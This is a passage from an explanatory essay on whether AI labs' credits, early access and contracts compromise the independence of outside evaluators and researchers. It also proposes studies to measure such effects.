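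Factories were chosen at random to change systems, so selection can't explain the result. But the experiment changed several rules at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of who pays. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a central fund could pay AI evaluators too, but the evaluators would still need the lab's permission for early access.

### What is known about AI recipients

No published study appears to have tested whether credits, free seats or early access make recipients less critical of a lab. The closest work covers citations and conflicts of interest, and does not measure whether papers criticize their funders. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) compares how often other papers cite industry-funded and publicly funded AI research. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) maps which authors in natural language processing have ties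 to companies, and argues that the field resembles medicine in its need for resources and its value to business.

Contractual limits are much better documented. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. Both companies had said publicly in September that evaluators should have editorial freedom. They feared that embedded evaluators, who work inside their offices, would carry trade secrets to rivals. A person who knew about earlier dealings said that the information labs consider secret can overlap with what an evaluator needs to explain a model's risks.

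Reuters' sources asked for anonymity because the talks were private, so their anonymity is poor evidence that evaluators fear retaliation. The labs also considered barring an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time, which could make evaluators more dependent. An evaluator that works with several labs loses less if one shuts it out, just as a startup that uses several providers does.

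Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators, set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), exclude those that own shares in the company they evaluate. An open letter with more than 100 signatories, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), had asked for more, saying that evaluators should keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the labs, and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

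Labs could fix restrictive contracts by adopting better clauses, and the public can see whether they do. Self-censorship is harder to fix, because an evaluator with complete editorial control may still want to be invited back next year. A ban on paying for favorable findings also doesn't stop a lab from choosing a gentler evaluator next time. A promise of access for several years would help, because the evaluator could publish an unflattering report in the first year without risking its access in the second.

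### Recipients who criticized

Some recipients have published things their benefactors would not have wanted. When the first Meta election papers came out in July 2023, Nick Clegg, the company's president of global affairs, said they added to evidence that its platforms alone do not cause harmful polarization. Academics who produced the studies disagreed, according to Tech Policy Press. They had also objected to Meta's plan to release the statement before the papers, and Meta held it back.

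In a smaller example from January 2026, two of the four scientists who wrote the study of hidden industry ties disclosed in it that they belong to a University of Washington center that has received money and Azure credits from Microsoft. Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, is one of the four companies whose ties the scientists counted. Their findings are unfavorable to Microsoft, though more so to Meta.

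On September 29, 2026, the evaluator Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* that the usual access, a look at the finished model shortly before release, could not have caught recent incidents that began much earlier in development. Seven weeks later, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including Apollo and METR. OpenAI chose METR despite its unflattering findings on GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Anthropic likewise let METR into its offices eight months after METR had criticized one of its risk reports.

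These cases show that dependence doesn't always silence people, and they are evidence against the idea that labs routinely drop their critics. They are weaker evidence about ordinary recipients. METR and Apollo are well known, and in autumn 2026 the labs were under public pressure to let them in, so dropping either would have made news. A graduate student whose application for more credits was rejected would get no press coverage and might never learn why. Apollo was also asking for more access, which is less risky than reporting a bad safety result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approved of OpenAI's choices but thought the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised.

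### Whether outsiders fill the gap

Anyone with an API account can test a released model, and a researcher who takes Anthropic's credits can criticize OpenAI. Social media research suggests that outsiders study some of the topics that funded scientists neglect. Papers on how platforms work came mostly from authors without industry ties. They got about twice as many citations per paper as those on misinformation sharing, but there were only about half as many of them.

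Experienced outsiders may be scarcer. In the same study, authors with six or more papers on social media in the leading journals almost always had industry ties. Companies may seek out successful scientists, or company data may help scientists succeed. In AI, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* summarizes surveys of the field that describe auditors as lacking common standards, tools and protections and working mostly in well-resourced places.

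Nobody can replace a recipient that has seen an unreleased model, a lab's internal monitoring or records of how people use a chatbot. Laws could eventually give more people this access, as Illinois plans to do with compulsory audits. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets the state certify independent evaluators but, according to Kalkar and colleagues, does not require any lab to hire one. The argument that dependence silences recipients is therefore strongest for internal systems and weak for a public chatbot, which thousands of people with no ties to its developer test every day.

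### A study that could decide the matter

The best available test would compare applicants who received credits or free seats with applicants who did not. Researchers would collect each person's public statements for two years before and after the decision, including papers, blog posts and social media posts. Readers who did not know who had won a grant would mark which statements criticized the lab. If A is the share of accepted applicants who criticized the lab in a year, and R is the share of rejected ones, the effect of the grant is

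effect = (A after − A before) − (R after − R before)

Suppose 20 percent of both accepted and rejected grant applicants criticized the lab before the decision, and afterwards 14 percent of the accepted applicants and 18 percent of the rejected ones did. The grant would then have cut criticism by 4 percentage points. If recipients had already been less critical before they applied or won, that earlier gap would be due to selection.

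Rejected applicants may become more critical out of disappointment, which would make recipients look silenced by comparison. A lottery among qualified applicants would not remove this bias, but researchers could check whether the rejected group's criticism jumps right after the decision. They could also count criticism of rival labs, because a busy recipient may say less about every lab, while a cautious one would say less only about the lab that supports it.

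Free usage also lets recipients run more tests on the lab's own model, so they may publish more criticism and more praise. The study should report the number of critical findings as well as their share. If credits raised the number, they would increase public scrutiny even if they made each recipient slightly more lenient.

If the starting rate were 20 percent, a study would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 10 percent, and about 900 in each to detect a fall to 15 percent. OpenAI's program for academic researchers drew more than enough applicants.

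Timing could help show why recipients hold back criticism. Recipients who hope for renewal should become more outspoken once that hope is gone, whereas a confidentiality clause may still bind them after the credits expire. Applicants could also register the tests they plan to run, as medical researchers register trials. If recipients ran the tests but left out the bad results, comparing the registry with what they published would reveal the omission.

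A lab would have to hand over its list of applicants, so the study would need its permission. Newsrooms could be studied without it. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) lists the Philadelphia Inquirer, the Minnesota Star Tribune and the Seattle Times among those that got grants, engineering help and credits through an OpenAI-funded program that began in 2024. Axios also discloses its own 2025 deal with OpenAI. Columbia University's Tow Center publishes a tracker of such deals, grants and lawsuits, according to CJR. Anyone could compare how these papers covered OpenAI before and after the funding with how similar papers without it did, and use their coverage of Google or Anthropic as a check. Local papers write about OpenAI less often than national ones do, so the comparison might detect only a large effect.

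There are too few independent evaluators for a statistical study, but the Gujarat experiment suggests another way to check them. After a model's release, a second team with no ties to the lab could rerun a random sample of the evaluator's tests and publish any differences in the results. The lab would have to keep the tested version available until the reruns were finished, and the team could not recheck findings that relied on private information.
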